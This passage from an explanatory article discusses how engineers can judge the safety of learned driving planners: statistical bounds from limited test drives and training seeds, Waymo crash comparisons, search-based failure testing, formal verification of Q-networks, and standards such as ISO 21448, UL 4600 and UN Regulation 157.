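The same arithmetic applies to training runs, which can produce very different planners from the same settings. If five runs all produce a good planner, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next run fails is 45%. With only one good run, the bound is 95%. Thousands of test drives with one trained network do not reduce this uncertainty, because they measure only that network.

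Anvar and colleagues tested each planner in 100 episodes, which gives 95% intervals of about 53% to 72% for the shorter training and 81% to 94% for the longer. The planner trained for longer was therefore almost certainly better in that traffic, but one training seed is not enough to establish how much planners usually improve with longer training.

The improvement was smaller in the other two tests. The success rate rose from 64% to 79% on a faster-running version of the motorway task, and from 62% to 73% on a merging task. A difference of 11 points between two sets of 100 drives could be due to chance.

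To judge a single planner, engineers need many test drives with the exact network they will install. Judging a training method requires many seeds, and engineers should report every run. A study that splits 1,000 drives evenly across 20 seeds is better for judging the method than one that uses all 1,000 on a single seed.

### Human drivers and driverless fleets

Engineers would need about 2.4 million km of driving without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a planner's crash rate is no higher than the American police-reported rate. That is 3,000 times the distance covered in one of the 2018 tests.

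Deaths are much rarer. The US road-safety agency NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, or one per 134 million km. To rule out a higher rate, a planner would have to drive about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death, or 500 million of the 800-metre episodes. If one death occurred, it would need about 395 million miles.

Driverless fleets have only recently covered distances on this scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's analysis of more than 220 million miles through March, in which Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

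Waymo's earlier figures are less precise because they come from a shorter distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.14 million miles driven through October 2023. The cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for the human benchmark. That is about three crashes, when human drivers would have had about 20. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles. The whole interval lies below the human rate, but the cars could have been anywhere from about 2 to 30 times as safe by this measure.

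A fair comparison also needs similar roads and the same definition of a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, separates crashes into eleven types, and takes its human rates from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Police records miss many minor crashes, while a simulator usually counts any contact between vehicles, so simulated planners look worse relative to people. But most of the simulated planners in the table had the advantage of receiving exact positions and speeds, which no real car has.

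Waymo's record comes from a complete driving system, so it is not evidence for any one learning method. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

### Does harder traffic make up for a short test?

Hoel and colleagues tested the planner in simulated traffic where the cars around the lorry changed speed unusually often. A kilometre in this simulation can therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary one, so comparing distances alone underestimates how severe the test was.

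If hard braking is 50 times as common in the simulator as on a motorway, 800 simulated kilometres contain as much of it as 40,000 motorway kilometres. For crashes caused by hard braking, the bound then improves from one per 267 km to one per 13,000 km. The factor of 50 is only an example, since Hoel and colleagues did not report the real figure.

With that information, engineers could correct for the harder traffic by importance sampling. Each crash counts in proportion to how common its circumstances are on real roads:

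$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,\frac{p_{\text{road}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ describes the traffic in that drive. If a situation is 50 times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as one-fiftieth of a crash.

This correction works only for situations that occur in the test. The other cars in the 2018 motorway simulation never changed lanes, so no number of episodes would have shown how the planner responds when another car cuts in. Hoel and colleagues also removed starting positions from which a crash was unavoidable. This is fair when judging the planner's choices, but it makes the crash rate lower than passengers would experience.

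Replayed recordings, which Waymo considers insufficient for testing, can make the crash rate too high or too low. If the car brakes hard in a replay, the vehicle behind may drive into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. The replay can also miss dangerous reactions by other drivers, which makes the rate too low.

### Looking for failures

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. If a planner fails in one drive out of 10,000, testers need 10,000 random drives on average to see the first failure. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier drives, or knowledge of the task, to choose drives that are more likely to fail.

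*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) tested two ordinary deep Q-networks with double and dueling extensions. One moved a cart to balance a pole, and the other drove an underpowered car up a hill. The method, called STARLA, starts with recorded episodes and joins the beginning of one to the end of another at a point where the network gives nearly the same Q-values in both. A separate model predicts which of the resulting episodes are likely to fail. The search keeps the most promising ones and repeats the process for up to ten generations. It then runs the final episodes with the agent to check whether they really fail.

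With equal numbers of test episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in the pole task, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In the hill task, the averages were 466 and 390. These gains are modest because the agents already failed often under random testing, in about a third of the pole episodes and an eighth of the hill episodes. STARLA also sometimes replaced what the agent observed with a similar recorded state to keep an episode on course, so some of the failures it found might not occur without those replacements.

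Search has a larger advantage when failures are rare. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested actor-critic agents that had succeeded in all of their last 100 training episodes. One used SAC to drive a simulated car along a track, and another used TQC to park. They used failures from earlier in training to teach a classifier which tracks or parking layouts were difficult. A genetic algorithm then altered the tracks and layouts to make failure more likely.

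| Task | Failures in 100 random set-ups | Failures in 100 set-ups from the best search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along a track | 1 | 42 |
| Parking | 1 | 27 |

The random result, in which the car left the track about 1% of the time, is a better estimate for ordinary tracks than the 42 failures, because the search chose difficult tracks. The search revealed weaknesses that a test with 99% success could easily have missed. After more training, the agents handled all of the failed set-ups, so the tasks were possible.

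The search that found the most failures often found similar ones. In the driving task, it found 42, while another version found only 11, but the car's behaviour in those 11 was more varied. Engineers who want to fix a planner may learn more from 11 varied failures than from 42 similar ones.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further and tested agents that failed in fewer than 0.25% of random episodes. Their method needs no record of training failures. The tester specifies which starting conditions make the task hardest, and the method tries those first while spreading its tests widely enough to find failures elsewhere. In the pole task, for example, it begins with the largest permitted starting speeds and angles.

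| Task | Random tests before the first failure | Failure-based tests before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 492 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 |
| Driving up a hill | 2,177 | 444 |
| Walking robot | 1,261 | 525 |

These are averages over 20 repeats. In the pole task, two established methods that use the reward to guide their search needed over 2,000 tests, more than four times as many as random testing. Every successful episode in that task earned the same reward, so the methods couldn't use it to identify episodes that had nearly failed. In the hill task, where low rewards surrounded the failures, one of those methods needed only 96 tests. The best search method therefore depends on the task. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the same method can find known failures in similar planners.

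The agents in the table used PPO and actor-critic methods. Lin and colleagues also examined where failures occurred for other algorithms, including QR-DQN, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. In each task, failures tended to cluster in the difficult regions whichever algorithm trained the agent, although some were scattered elsewhere. This suggests the approach could also work for Q-learning planners. Someone testing a motorway planner might start with small gaps and high closing speeds. But none of the tasks involved traffic, where the starting conditions include many vehicles and the difficult regions may be harder to guess.

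### Proving that a network avoids a mistake

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a chosen range, including untested ones. For example, engineers might want to prove that a Q-network never assigns the highest value to pulling out when a faster car is less than 40 metres behind.

Take a tiny network in which staying in lane always has a value of 80, and the value of pulling out depends only on the gap $g$ in metres:

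$$Q_{\text{out}}(g)=50+2\max(0,g-10)-2\max(0,g-20)$$

The two maximum terms are rectified linear units. For gaps between 0 and 40 metres, the first is at most 30 and the second is at least 0. A quick calculation with these limits gives an upper bound of 50 + 60 = 110, which is too high to prove anything.

The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the range at 20 metres. Below 20 metres, the second unit is zero, so the value is at most 70. Above 20 metres, the increases in the two units cancel out, so the value stays at 70. Pulling out is therefore worth less than staying for every gap in the range.

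A larger network has more units that can switch on or off, and each one can double the number of cases to check. Hoel and colleagues' convolutional network has 576 such units, and their fully connected one has 1,024. Verifiers avoid checking most of the cases by using limits on the units' values to show that many units cannot switch within a small range of inputs, but no known method is fast for every network of this kind.

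Solvers have been able to check networks of a similar size for years. In 2017, researchers used a solver called Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 rectified linear units and scored each of five possible turning instructions, much as a Q-network gives a value to each action. The solver proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. A counterexample is useful because it gives engineers an exact input for which the network makes the wrong choice.

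These proofs cover only single decisions. To show that a planner avoids crashes, engineers must also prove what happens after each decision, as the car and surrounding traffic move. They would start with a set of possible scenes, calculate every scene that could follow, and repeat this for each step of the drive. The set can grow very quickly. If all six of the lorry planner's actions were possible at every step, a 32-second drive would have about $8\times10^{24}$ action sequences. In practice, the network rules out many of them, but every other driver adds more possibilities.

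An alternative is to find a set of safe scenes, $C$, that the car can never leave. If $f$ gives the next scene and $w$ is anything the other drivers might do within stated limits, the condition is

$$f\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(s,a),\ w\big)\in C\quad\text{for every } s\in C \text{ and every allowed } w$$

This condition covers drives of any length but requires checking only one step. A suitable set is hard to find. As with a safety layer, the proof holds only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits, and if those limits are loose, a useful set may not exist.

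Verifying a safety layer is often easier, because engineers then do not need to prove that every choice by the Q-network is safe.

### What standards require of learned components

Much of the older approach to vehicle safety, including the standard ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a Q-network can overrate a dangerous lane change even when its software and hardware are working as intended.

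ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality." Developers have to identify conditions that could make a system behave dangerously, test it in those conditions, and look for unknown hazards. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Search-based tests can help find unknown hazards, and random tests and road mileage help estimate the remaining risk.

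ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specifically for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, failure analysis, and monitoring after release. A DQN planner collects its own training data in a simulator, so to justify that data, developers would also have to justify the simulated drivers, the reward, and the way the planner explored.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a structured argument, known as a safety case, that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It does not prescribe a particular technology or number of test kilometres. For a claim such as "the planner does not pull out in front of faster cars", the evidence might include a proof about the network, a search for counterexamples and road data on how other drivers behave. A collision rate from 100 simulated drives would support very little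 of that argument.

Some researchers have tried to connect DQN planners to these standards. In the thesis *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, Mirzarazi (2024) proposes a safety layer with eight features, including redundant agents, a block on unsafe actions and a fallback for conditions outside the system's intended use. Mirzarazi tests the approach in highway-env. In a safety case, such tests could show that the features work in the simulator, but other evidence would have to show that the results hold on real roads.

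UN vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them, unlike ISO and UL standards, which are not laws in themselves. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but a later amendment allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and tests on tracks and roads. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case, an audit of safety management, tests and monitoring in use.

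Regulation No. 157 also uses a competent and careful human driver as a standard. If another car cuts in and such a driver could avoid the crash, the system must avoid it too. An overall collision rate cannot show whether a planner meets this standard, because the standard applies to each situation separately. A planner could crash less often than people on average and still fail by hitting a car that a careful driver would have avoided.
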